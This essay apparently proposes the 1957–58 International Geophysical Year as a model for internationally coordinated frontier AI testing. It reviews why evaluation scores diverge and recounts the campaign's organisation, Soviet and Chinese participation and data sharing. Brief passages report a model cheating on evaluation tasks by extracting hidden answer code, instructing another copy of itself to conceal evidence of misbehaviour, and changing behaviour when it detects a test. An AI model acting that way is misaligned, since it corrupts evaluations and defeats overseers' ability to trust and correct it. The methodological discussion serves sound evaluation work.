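# Coordinated International Research Campaigns as a Model for Frontier AI Safety Science

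## What a research campaign is, and why AI risk measurements are hard to compare

A research campaign is a fixed-length programme in which many countries measure the same things by agreed methods and pool the results. Earth scientists have run such campaigns since the nineteenth century. It is an open question whether one could measure the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The answer depends largely on whether the United States and China would both take part, and on how much data each would withhold for security reasons.

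The best-known precedent is the International Geophysical Year (IGY), which ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, measured the Earth according to a common plan. They worked in 11 disciplines, according to NASA, and put their results into shared archives called the World Data Centers.

A campaign has a fixed period, so that everyone observes at the same time and each government knows when its commitment ends. Participants use common methods, so that when two readings differ, the cause is probably what they measured and not the instruments. They also pool their data. According to *Rockets, Radar, and Computers*, a history from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, the IGY's planners thought the exercise would be pointless without free exchange of data across borders.

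A research campaign differs from other kinds of international body. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, owns its instruments and has no closing date. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check whether states are keeping their promises, so a bad finding amounts to an accusation, whereas a campaign doesn't check anyone's compliance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes no measurements of its own but reviews what other scientists have published, as the International AI Safety Report does for AI. Such reviews depend on studies that can be compared, and AI studies mostly can't be.

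### What testers measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most evaluations measure capability by giving the model tasks and counting its successes. The tasks may be exam questions, as in GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. Other tasks require the model to work as an agent, using software tools over many steps. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

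Someone worried about misuse wants to know the most a model could do for a determined user. Testers therefore put effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to draw out a model's best performance.

Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving or cheating. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using different prompts might well report a different rate. A model may also change its behaviour when something in its input suggests a test, and it may not mention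 having noticed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government institutes, covers this problem in its guide *Best Practice*.

Human uplift studies test whether people with access to a model do better at a harmful task than people without it. Capability scores are a poor guide to this. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but as METR (2026) noted in discussing a later trial, nobody knew how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks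 that together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial found no evidence of uplift on its main measure, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps. The models tested were also from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

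The result is harder to interpret alongside other uplift studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One compared 15 small teams and found no significant difference. Another put eight people in a wet lab. A third gave 57 novices biology problems at a computer and found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. Its models were of about the same generation as those in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A reader who saw only the headline figures might conclude either that AI of that period quadrupled a beginner's ability or that it did nothing. Both the novice study and the trial by Hong and colleagues can be right, because answering questions at a computer and keeping cells alive are different tasks.

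Researchers use the word "uplift" differently, which is partly why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. Safety researchers use it with risk in mind, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain.

Finally, incident data come from use outside the test. OpenAI chose to tell METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI knew of these incidents because it monitors its internal use extensively. A company that monitored less closely would have fewer incidents to report, so raw counts are unreliable for comparing developers.

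### Why two testers get different scores

Test setups can differ even in small details. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, compared how four public software packages run GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same questions, but they differ in their prompts and default temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ran from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone could produce that spread.

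Agent tests are more sensitive because the tester also chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

The clearest documented case concerns how much computing a tester allows. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In 2026 AISI ran its set of short hacking tasks under different caps and expressed the results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and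 around 4 hours with 50 million, on the same tasks. For the strongest models then available, the same change in the cap raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures. The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons on these tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Two governments could therefore disagree about the pace of progress only because they set different token budgets.

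Could a tester simply correct for the budget afterwards? The technical work behind the AISI figures suggests not. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, treat a score as a curve. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the score at budget *t* is

S(*t*) = (attempts solved within *t* tokens) ÷ (all attempts),

and a published result is usually one point on that curve. The curves have very different shapes. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation and on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added almost nothing. No single conversion factor covers both.

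Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without that feedback.

Chance also makes results hard to compare. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well models use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, so a tester who ran it once could have published either number in good faith. The model took different routes on different runs, and the second AI model that graded it wrote new marking criteria each time.

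The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, even when the model answers each question the same way every time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range to expect with a different set of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87% might be no better.

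Scoring rules can have a larger effect than all of this. METR also publishes time horizons, but at a 50% chance of success, so its figures measure a different quantity from AISI's. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, which seems right, and it deserves credit for publishing them all. If three institutes had each used a different rule and published only one figure, they would have appeared to be describing different models.

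Testers may not even have run the same model. Companies update models without changing their names, and several hosting services may offer the same open model. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for storing evaluation results, compares official records from a public test suite with fresh local runs. In one case, the two runs followed the same procedure but drew different examples. In another, the official record contained empty answers, all scored zero, where the local run had produced text.

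All this would matter less if testers published enough detail for others to work out why their results differ. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. But 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting that a second tester would need to repeat the run, so in most cases nobody can tell which gaps those are.

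### What a campaign might add

If institutes in a dozen countries agreed on the model version, token budget, scaffold, number of runs and scoring rule before starting, their results would be comparable. Most of the differences described above would disappear, and statisticians could estimate the rest.

Using identical methods for every model can understate some models' abilities, though. The Network's guide recommends that scoring always be the same across models but lets prompts and settings vary, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do. Epoch AI describes a similar choice between a standard scaffold, which makes comparison fair, and the leading commercial products, which come closer to showing what a model can do at its best. A campaign that fixed everything would risk publishing underestimates, but if each institute chose its own elicitation methods,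 the results would again be hard to compare.

A campaign could also leave a baseline, a dated record of what the models of one period could do, with the tasks and methods preserved so that later testers could repeat them. At present, year-to-year changes in scores reflect both progress in the models and changes in how people test them. The weakness of a baseline is that AI models improve until the old tests are too easy for them. An instrument from 1957 can still measure the Earth's magnetic field, but tasks that challenge today's models may be useless for comparing models two years from now. Planners would have to include tasks well beyond current ability, which means predicting the direction of progress, and they could be wrong.

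Results that rival states both trust are the hardest to supply and perhaps the most valuable. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign government would have more reason to doubt the results than METR's usual readers. Official testing does not settle the matter either, because China does not belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose institutes have begun to test models jointly. The Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

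The Chinese government has little reason to accept an American measurement of how well a Chinese model can hack, and the same is true in reverse. If staff from both countries had run the same test on the same model and got the same result, each government could rely on its own people's work. But both teams would need to see the test questions, which testers have good reason to keep secret. Developers can train models on published questions, which ruins the test, and some questions about weapons or cyberattacks are themselves dangerous.

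## How the International Geophysical Year was organized, 1950–1958

The IGY took its basic design from two earlier polar campaigns. Karl Weyprecht, an Austrian geophysicist, returned from an Arctic expedition in the early 1870s convinced that single expeditions taught geophysicists little, because nobody could compare their readings with others taken elsewhere at the same time. In 1875 he proposed a ring of stations around the northern polar region to make simultaneous observations for a year with the same instruments and methods. He died in 1881, a year before the first International Polar Year began. According to Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues (2020), in *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)*, 12 countries took part between August 1882 and August 1883, recording weather, drifting ice, the Earth's magnetic field and the aurora.

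The second polar year, in 1932–33, drew 44 countries despite the economic depression. It produced the first weather maps of the entire Northern Hemisphere and the first systematic studies of the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. When the Second World War began, the only copy of its observations was often at a single institution on one side or the other, and the Oughtred Society's *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year 1957-58* reports that the war destroyed stacks of them. The IGY's planners later arranged for several archives, the World Data Centers, partly to prevent another such loss. They also wrote long histories of both polar years, a practice that the International Science Council (2017) regards as one way each campaign won support for the next.

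### The dinner of 5 April 1950

Most accounts of the IGY begin with a dinner that the physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail gave at a house in Silver Spring, Maryland, for Sydney Chapman, a visiting British geophysicist. Chapman had come to see results from rockets that Van Allen's group had sent into the upper atmosphere. Van Allen recalled three decades later, in *Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, that Lloyd Berkner, an American radio scientist, asked Chapman over brandy whether it was about time for another polar year. Chapman had been thinking the same. They settled on 1957–58, 25 years after the second polar year and close to the next expected peak of solar activity. Before the evening ended, Chapman, Berkner and another guest, Wallace Joyce, had agreed on how to get the idea adopted.

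Van Allen used to say that his wife Abigail's chocolate layer cake was the real basis for the IGY. Korsmo (2007), in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, accepts the account of the dinner but argues that the campaign grew out of many small decisions by many groups. Berkner had been executive secretary of the US military's Research and Development Board, whose committees brought officers and civilian scientists together. The board's panels and working groups had considered every IGY topic five to ten years earlier, and many of their members later joined IGY committees.

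Korsmo's best example is a panel on radio propagation that reported in late 1950, some months after the dinner. It said the world had too few ionospheric stations in the right places and recommended a north–south chain of them near longitude 75° W. Two years later, the plans for the IGY included two further chains, one through Europe and one through the Far East. This is good evidence that military planning influenced the content of the IGY, but weaker evidence that anyone on the board had a worldwide campaign in mind before Berkner spoke.

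The legend is about right on who proposed the campaign and when it would run, but it is a poor guide to what the campaign contained. The men at dinner were discussing a polar year, and most of the eventual programme came from people who weren't there. Berkner and Chapman's connections still mattered a great deal. They knew the bodies whose approval they needed, and the first approved the proposal within six months.

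### From a polar year to a geophysical one

The proposal went to a meeting of about 20 geophysicists in California in May 1950, then to a larger conference in Pennsylvania in July. In September it reached the Mixed Commission on the Ionosphere in Brussels, a joint body of three international scientific unions. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, thinks the plan was almost certain to go ahead once the commission had endorsed it. The commission passed the plan to the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation to which the unions and national academies belonged.

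At a session that Chapman chaired in Brussels in August 1951, the Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal proposed widening the program to the whole Earth, with observations at the equator as much as at the poles. The World Meteorological Organization, an intergovernmental body whose help the planners wanted, strongly agreed. Chapman accepted the change and ICSU approved it, which gave countries far from either pole an obvious reason to take part. Bulkeley also credits Egedal with the new name, but Korsmo credits Chapman.

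ICSU created the special committee, CSAGI, on 16 May 1952, and it first met in Brussels that October, according to NASA's *70 Years Ago*. Chapman became president, Berkner vice-president, and the Belgian physicist Marcel Nicolet secretary-general. They chose eighteen months so that the campaign would cover a full year in both hemispheres.

In its invitations, CSAGI named the upper atmosphere as the main subject but welcomed other ideas. By spring 1953 the proposed programme included 26 countries and covered nearly all of the Earth sciences. CSAGI had hoped for more countries, and in 1954 it opened the campaign to any country that formed a national committee, whether or not it belonged to ICSU. By November 1957 the number of countries had reached 67.

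Members of CSAGI represented scientific disciplines, not countries. The committee grew from five members to 30 and held five full assemblies between 1953 and 1958, along with regional meetings. National committees proposed projects, and an international committee for each discipline assembled these into a plan, checking for gaps in geographic coverage and duplicated effort. A CSAGI "reporter" coordinated each subject. Alan Shapley of the US National Bureau of Standards, for instance, was the reporter for World Days, the dates on which stations made extra observations together. He and his colleagues drafted a manual on World Days, sent several versions out for review and published the last one in the IGY's official *Annals*.

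The plan depended on agreed methods. By 1954 CSAGI was asking participants to standardize their observing techniques and timing, and countries with spare instruments lent them to stations elsewhere. Weyprecht's ideal of identical instruments could not be achieved on this scale. The Soviet programme alone needed 400 types of equipment, 30 of them new, and imported some of it from Denmark and West Germany. CSAGI's rule, as Korsmo puts it, was to standardize measurements as far as possible.

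### Who paid, and how many took part

Each national committee, not CSAGI, raised the money for its own country's work, including the stations. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee in March 1953 under Joseph Kaplan, a physicist at UCLA. It had 16 core members, and its panels and working groups drew in nearly 200 more scientists, according to the National Research Council's *Forging the Future of Space Science* (2010). The committee's 1954 programme outline, *The International Geophysical Year*, described the observing already under way in each region as a substantial base to build on.

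Congress had to supply the rest of the money. *Insider notes on the International Geophysical Year* (2008), a letter in *Physics Today*, repeats Kaplan's story about taking the key congressman to lunch. The congressman was unmoved by arguments for Antarctic science, so Kaplan, who chaired his university's athletics committee, talked about college football for half an hour. The congressman then asked what project needed money. The story is second-hand and decades old, but Congress did approve the money. *The International Geophysical Year*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the result at more than 1,100 grants worth over $43 million. That sum covers grants, so it probably omits much of what the armed forces spent on ships and aircraft. The US committee had also promised Congress that it would not ask for more money and that the programme would end in 1958.

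The Soviet Union originally allocated 13 million roubles to the IGY, but by 1958 the expected total was about 25 million. Bulkeley found that directors of Soviet institutes had been diverting IGY funds to other purposes, a standard practice in Soviet management. About 50 Soviet stations missed the opening date. CSAGI could do nothing about this, because it had no money to withhold and no authority over national committees.

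The delays led to a dispute about the closing date. Soviet scientists had lost so much data through late starts that they wanted another year to justify the expense, and several other countries were in the same position. The Americans objected because of their promise to Congress. The two sides agreed to continue observing through 1959 under different names. The Americans called the extra year the International Geophysical Cooperation, while the Soviet committee kept calling it the IGY.

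Estimates of how many people took part differ by a factor of 30. Lyubovtseva and colleagues give about 300,000 people at 4,000 stations, and *Issues in Science and Technology* repeats the figure as "nearly 300,000 scientists". Lipuma (2022), in *Celebrating the 65th anniversary of the International Geophysical Year*, gives 10,000 scientists. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing, and neither is backed by a list of participants.

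Bulkeley, citing the *Annals*, gives a total of 2,456 fixed stations, of which the United States ran 558, the Soviet Union 223 and Britain 129. Three hundred thousand people would mean an average of about 120 per station, which seems too high because many stations were small outposts on ice or mountains. Lyubovtseva and colleagues credit the Soviet Union with more than 500 stations, over twice the number in the *Annals*. They most likely include the ordinary weather network, since they also describe the 4,000 stations as meteorological.

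A total of 300,000 is believable only if it includes weather observers, amateurs, students and others loosely connected to the work, so it should not be given as a number of scientists. Bulkeley writes of tens of thousands of scientific and support staff, and Korsmo of tens of thousands of scientists, plus volunteers, teachers and students. "Tens of thousands" is as precise as the evidence allows. The work was also dangerous, and 100 people are known to have died in accidents or of sudden illness during the five years of preparation and observing.

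### World Days

Most stations followed regular schedules so that observers around the world took readings at the same time. But some experiments were too expensive to run continuously, and some events deserved closer attention than the routine schedule gave them. *The Day-to-Day Coordination of IGY Observations* (Shapley, 1959) describes how the organizers handled both. A published calendar set some dates for additional observations in advance, and a warning system added others at a few hours' notice. The warning system's communications network also carried brief summaries of notable events on the Sun and the Earth.

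The calendar listed Regular World Days and World Meteorological Intervals, which were ten-day periods for weather observers. A third category, Special World Intervals, depended on solar eruptions, which can cause magnetic storms on Earth. Observers wanted every instrument running when a storm began. A radio forecasting station at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, served as the World Warning Agency. Every day it received reports from forecasting centres in other countries, and at 16:00 universal time it decided whether to declare an alert, meaning that a storm might be developing, or a Special World Interval, meaning that one looked imminent. The world's weather-service networks carried the message to regional centres and on to the observing stations. American time-signal radio stations also broadcast it in a simple code.

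The alert system had its first test on 24 June 1957, a week before the IGY officially opened. While stations were rehearsing, Soviet observers detected the beginnings of a large solar flare. Their institute near Moscow suggested an alert, and the American agency at Fort Belvoir called one the next day. After a second flare, the agency declared a Special World Interval on 30 June, the day before the opening, and some disciplines later added that day to their records. The Soviet institute and the American agency were making operational decisions together within hours, in a system whose Moscow centre also served twelve other countries.

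The forecasts were mediocre. According to the National Research Council's *World Days and Communications Program* (1965), the agency called 40 alerts and 29 Special World Intervals during the IGY, and magnetic disturbances followed 16 of the intervals. The agency declared an interval ahead of eight of the 15 major storms and missed five completely, including the most severe of the eighteen months. Stations still recorded the missed storms, though in less detail, because their regular schedules continued.

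### From a radio pulse to a pooled record

In ionospheric research, readings from individual stations became part of a worldwide record. The ionosphere reflects radio waves, and before satellites, long-distance radio depended on it. Stations probed it by sending short radio pulses straight up and timing the echoes. *IGY Bulletin, Number 3, September 1957* (2021), a summary of the American programme's newsletter, explains that a denser layer of electrons reflects a higher frequency, so a transmitter that sweeps through the frequencies gets echoes from successive layers. The instrument plots the echoes as an ionogram, a graph of height against frequency.

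Two standard formulas turn the graph into physical quantities. If an echo takes *t* seconds to return and *c* is the speed of light, the apparent height of the layer is

*h* = *ct* ÷ 2,

so an echo after two thousandths of a second puts the layer at about 300 kilometres. (The true height is a little lower, because the charged gas slows the pulse.) The densest part of a layer with *N* electrons per cubic metre reflects vertical waves up to a frequency, in hertz, of roughly

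*f* = 9√*N*.

If the echoes from a layer disappear above 9 million hertz, its peak density is therefore about a million million electrons per cubic metre.

Someone then had to read the numbers off each ionogram, a step called scaling. Ionograms often have blurred or missing traces, and two careful people can read them differently, so agreed rules covered what to measure and which symbols to use for doubtful or absent values. From 1952 the National Bureau of Standards had followed, as far as it could, conventions from an international radio conference in Geneva. New observing and scaling procedures took effect on 1 January 1957, giving stations six months to practise before the IGY opened. Every station had to learn of such changes, and the unions' publications helped spread them. In May 1957 the bulletin of URSI (1957), the international union for radio science, carried circular letters on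 World Days and the guide to the World Data Centers.

Stations sent their figures to the data centers, and some of the figures also appeared in print. The National Bureau of Standards' *Ionospheric Data* (1958), issued on 24 February, contains tables and graphs from sources around the world. It also includes a sample ionogram taken over Maui in October 1957 and the rules for symbols and median values, so a reader could check what a number meant without writing to the station that produced it.

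Ionospheric stations used transmitters of different designs, but they all reported a frequency and a time, which have the same units everywhere. Agreeing on scaling, the method for reading these values from the records, therefore removed much of the remaining disagreement. An AI test score has no unit outside the test that produced it, so AI institutes would also have to agree on the test itself.

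### How the Soviet Union joined

Joining the IGY committed a government to very little. Its academy of sciences accepted the invitation, no treaty was required, and each country wrote its own programme and ran its own stations. CSAGI's seats went to scientific disciplines, so countries had no formal national votes. Governments that would have refused a diplomatic agreement with their enemies could therefore still let their scientists take part.

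At first, however, the Soviet Academy of Sciences had almost no presence in the bodies that ICSU coordinated, and no Soviet scientist took part in the early discussions. Contact was risky on both sides. In the Soviet Union, a campaign against "cosmopolitan" influence had reached geology in 1949, and several leading geologists had lost their posts or their lives. Vladimir Belousov, who later helped lead the Soviet IGY, was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities as equal to Soviet ones. In the United States, congressional investigators were questioning scientists about communist sympathies. Western astronomers had also offended their Soviet colleagues by cancelling a 1951 congress in Leningrad because of the Korean War.

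On 8 September 1952, nearly two and a half years after the dinner, ICSU sent the first invitation that Bulkeley could verify. One department of the Soviet Academy gave a favourable internal reply in January 1953, while another held the letter for months. Stalin died that March. ICSU sent three more invitations during the year, and on 4 March 1954 the Academy's president told Chapman that it would soon join. Bulkeley connects the decision with a wider opening, since the Academy was campaigning for more contact with foreign scientists and the Soviet Union was about to enter UNESCO. Russian scientists had also played a large part in both polar years.

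Accounts differ on what happened next, at CSAGI's assembly in Rome in autumn 1954. Korsmo writes that Soviet scientists listened in silence as the meeting approved an American-sponsored plan to launch satellites. Bulkeley, who used the Academy's records, writes that they weren't in the room. His account is more reliable here because it follows the delegates' movements almost day by day. Four Soviet delegates met CSAGI's officers privately in a hotel on 25 September, then left for a research tour of volcanoes in southern Italy while Moscow was still sorting out their credentials. They returned for the closing session on 4 October, where Belousov announced that the Academy hoped to take part in everything.

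In the hotel, the Soviet delegates had asked for seats for large countries and for subjects such as seismology and gravity to be included. CSAGI's officers explained that unions, not countries, nominated members, but assured them that something could easily be arranged. The Academy later simply told Nicolet who its two representatives would be. Chapman and his colleagues seem to have cared more about getting the Soviet Union in than about following their rules strictly, and they were probably right.

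Soviet entry made the campaign bigger, as each side had an incentive not to look like the junior partner. At Brussels in 1955 the Soviet delegation offered new seismic stations in the Arctic and 15 of the 48 research ships planned for the IGY. Soviet plans for studying ice prompted the Americans to enlarge their own.

CSAGI was less apolitical than its constitution suggested. The US government had long wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica, and early in 1955 Berkner, then CSAGI's vice-president, worked with a White House Cold War committee on a way to do it. He asked for a quick planning meeting in Paris, outside CSAGI's framework, that would invite only the eight countries with announced Antarctic plans. Georges Laclavère, the French scientific union officer who had to convene it, knew that he would be dealing with Soviet colleagues for years to come. The scheme failed because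 he put the union's interests ahead of his allies' policy and sent Belousov the papers. Belousov reached Paris on the third day and, after some bargaining over sites, secured Soviet stations in the interior of the continent.

### Why mainland China stayed out

No comparable effort saved China's participation. The Communists had won the civil war on the mainland in 1949, and the Nationalist government had moved to Taiwan. Both governments claimed to represent the whole country. CSAGI reportedly invited academies on both sides in 1952. *China and the International Geophysical Year* (Wang and Zhang, 2010) reconstructs Beijing's response from Chinese archives and diaries. The foreign ministry asked what China stood to gain and told the Chinese Academy of Sciences to consult the military. The Academy decided to wait for Moscow and did not reply to CSAGI.

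After Moscow decided to join, the head of the Soviet IGY committee urged Beijing in March 1955 to do the same, and Belousov pressed the case during a long visit. The Chinese Academy agreed on 18 June. In September its vice-president, the meteorologist Zhu Kezhen, told CSAGI that China would take part but would find it difficult if Taiwan did too. CSAGI replied that all scientists were welcome and added two days later that Taiwan had no IGY committee, which allowed both sides to proceed as if the problem were resolved.

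China then planned a much larger programme, increasing the number of participating weather stations from five to 90 and building two stations in Lhasa. According to Zhu, the foreign currency for instruments alone was more than double what the Nationalists had spent on all scientific research in a year. Soviet suppliers took advantage, raising the price of one radar system from 50,000 to 300,000 roubles within months, and China cut its order from eight to three.

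In September 1956 the US State Department, alarmed to find Chinese delegates at a CSAGI assembly in Barcelona, prompted the Nationalist government to apply. Taiwan's academy belonged to ICSU, so Chapman felt unable to refuse. Zhu looked for a compromise and wrote in April 1957 that scientists from Taiwan could attend if they acknowledged Beijing as China's sole representative. CSAGI's last offer, in June, was to drop the word "national" from the list of participants and print separate entries for Chinese committees in Peking and Taipei.

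Beijing still saw this as "two Chinas". Zhu and the other scientists wanted to protest without withdrawing, and to get foreign data through the Soviet Union if necessary. The foreign ministry overruled them, and Beijing withdrew on 29 June 1957, two days before the IGY opened. When the Soviet committee tried to mediate the following year, Zhu Gangkun, one of Chapman's former students, refused on Beijing's behalf. His *Letter to the Deputy Chairman of the Soviet Committee of the MGG* (1958), held in the Wilson Center's archive, demands that CSAGI expel Taiwan and rules out any arrangement with two Chinese committees.

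Wang and Zhang conclude that governments on both sides ultimately decided how scientists could cooperate, and the two cases support this. Working through a non-governmental union made it easy for Moscow to join once it wanted to. But the union could not resolve the dispute when two governments each claimed to represent the same country and a third had reasons to stir up the conflict.

Chinese stations kept observing, and some of their readings reached American scientists through the data center in Moscow. But the pressure within China to process the results faded. Monthly weather reports stopped after September 1957, and no reports on geomagnetism or seismology ever appeared. By May 1958, only the sunspot observations and the ionospheric readings from World Days were still coming out on schedule. Wang and Zhang suspect that an obligation to foreign partners would have kept more of the reports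 going, though they admit nobody can be sure.

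## What the IGY's participants shared and what they kept secret

The countries that stayed in the IGY did take on an obligation to foreign partners to send their measurements to the World Data Centers. CSAGI made a data plan for each discipline and set out the details in a series of Guides to Data Exchange, first issued in 1957, according to the International Council for Science's *World Data Center System*. The guides defined which measurements counted as open and, for ocean data, also set time limits. These limits became less strict after the IGY, according to a mid-1960s manual from the IOC, an intergovernmental commission on oceanography. Stations sent most of their data on paper or photographic film, although CSAGI had advised in 1955 that the centers should also prepare for punched cards and tape, which the computers of the time could read.

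IGY participants had to share their measurements but not their conclusions, and they did not have to send the resulting papers to any data center. Korsmo (2010), in *The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System*, found that the system's designers wanted scientists to have full and open access to the data but also meant to respect each investigator's right to publish.

It also covered only the observations that a country had declared part of its IGY programme. Bulkeley describes a meeting in Moscow on 10 March 1958 at which eighteen men from powerful Soviet organizations discussed how much ocean data they had to hand over. They saw the value of keeping all the data at World Data Center B, but they did not want to send abroad the "internal observations" that Soviet scientists were making under the national Five-Year Plan. They decided that the center would hold both IGY and internal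 data, keep them strictly apart, and release only the data with an IGY label. Any government could do the same without outsiders knowing what it had left out.

### Two complete archives and a third in pieces

A conference in Brussels approved the final plan for the data centers in April 1957, less than three months before the IGY opened. Archibald Day, a British vice-admiral, had coordinated the plan. Each discipline would have at least three centers. The American and Soviet academies each offered to cover every discipline, according to the World Data Center for Geomagnetism, Kyoto, and their archives became World Data Centers A and B. Other countries and organizations divided the third set, C, among themselves. The *Foreword* to a 1957 number of the journal *Polar Record* lists Denmark and Japan for geomagnetism, Britain for glaciology, and the World Meteorological Organization for weather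 records, among others. The hosts paid for their own centers and had to supply any researcher with copies at minimum cost.

The planners gave practical rather than political reasons for keeping three sets of the data. *Polar Record* mentions insurance against loss or destruction, and geographical convenience. Korsmo's archival study likewise gives protection against "catastrophic destruction" and easier access for researchers and students. Polar-year data had been lost in wartime, so anyone planning for catastrophe in 1957 was probably thinking of another war. With a complete set each, neither Washington nor Moscow could cut the other off from the record. That must have made the plan easier for both governments to accept, even if nobody wrote it down.

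The centers received material directly and then exchanged copies, so a country did not have to send everything three times. In the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Doing Things with Data*, the historian Elena Aronova describes them as working largely as giant copying houses. She argues in a longer summary for the institute that the data hardly flowed at all unless somebody kept pushing, although planners liked to talk of "torrents" of data flowing in and out. Both the American and the Soviet centers counted the pieces of data they received and sent, and came to treat data as a currency. The geophysicists who ran the Soviet center regularly told their patrons that the Soviet Union was getting more than it gave.

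In private, however, Soviet scientists were disappointed with what they received. Sending data to Moscow as well as to the Western centers was optional, and few national committees outside the Eastern bloc did so. A later report on World Data Center B, the Moscow center, shows that in many categories the data for 1957–59 came from fewer than half of the IGY's committees. Moscow could therefore receive more data than it sent and still have none from a large part of the world. The center, which was split between two institutes covering eight and five disciplines, also started late and wasn't operating until 1958.

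*Between Stalinism and Infrastructural Globalism* (Olšáková, 2017) uses archives in Prague, Berlin and Warsaw to show that exchange within the Eastern bloc ran through Moscow. In 1959, when observing continued under a new name, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia each exchanged information with the Soviet Union but not directly with one another. East Germany and Bulgaria were the only pair that dealt directly. Moscow could not control all exchange, however, and the Czechoslovak warning center near Prague, which reported to Moscow, also made its observations available to institutions in Western Europe. Olšáková places World Data Center B in Geneva and C in Moscow, which conflicts with the list in *Polar Record* and with the Soviet records that Bulkeley used.

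### Why armed forces wanted the data

Aronova counts thirteen IGY disciplines and finds that all of them had direct military implications. The least obvious case may be gravity. To hit a target on another continent, a missile crew needs to know where the launch site and the target are in relation to each other. Surveyors on land could measure from hilltop to hilltop, but they could not do that across an ocean. They could instead fix positions on each continent by the stars, measuring angles against the local vertical, which they found with a plumb line or a level. Mountains and dense rock pull a plumb line slightly to one side, and that shifts the calculated position. One second of arc, 1/3,600 of a degree, corresponds on the ground to

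40,000 km ÷ (360 × 3,600) ≈ 31 metres,

so a plumb line that is off by ten seconds misplaces the site by about 300 metres. Gravity measurements allow surveyors to correct for this. Military and intelligence agencies paid for almost all the work of the leading research group on the Earth's shape, at Ohio State University, according to Cloud (2000), in *Crossing the Olentangy River*.

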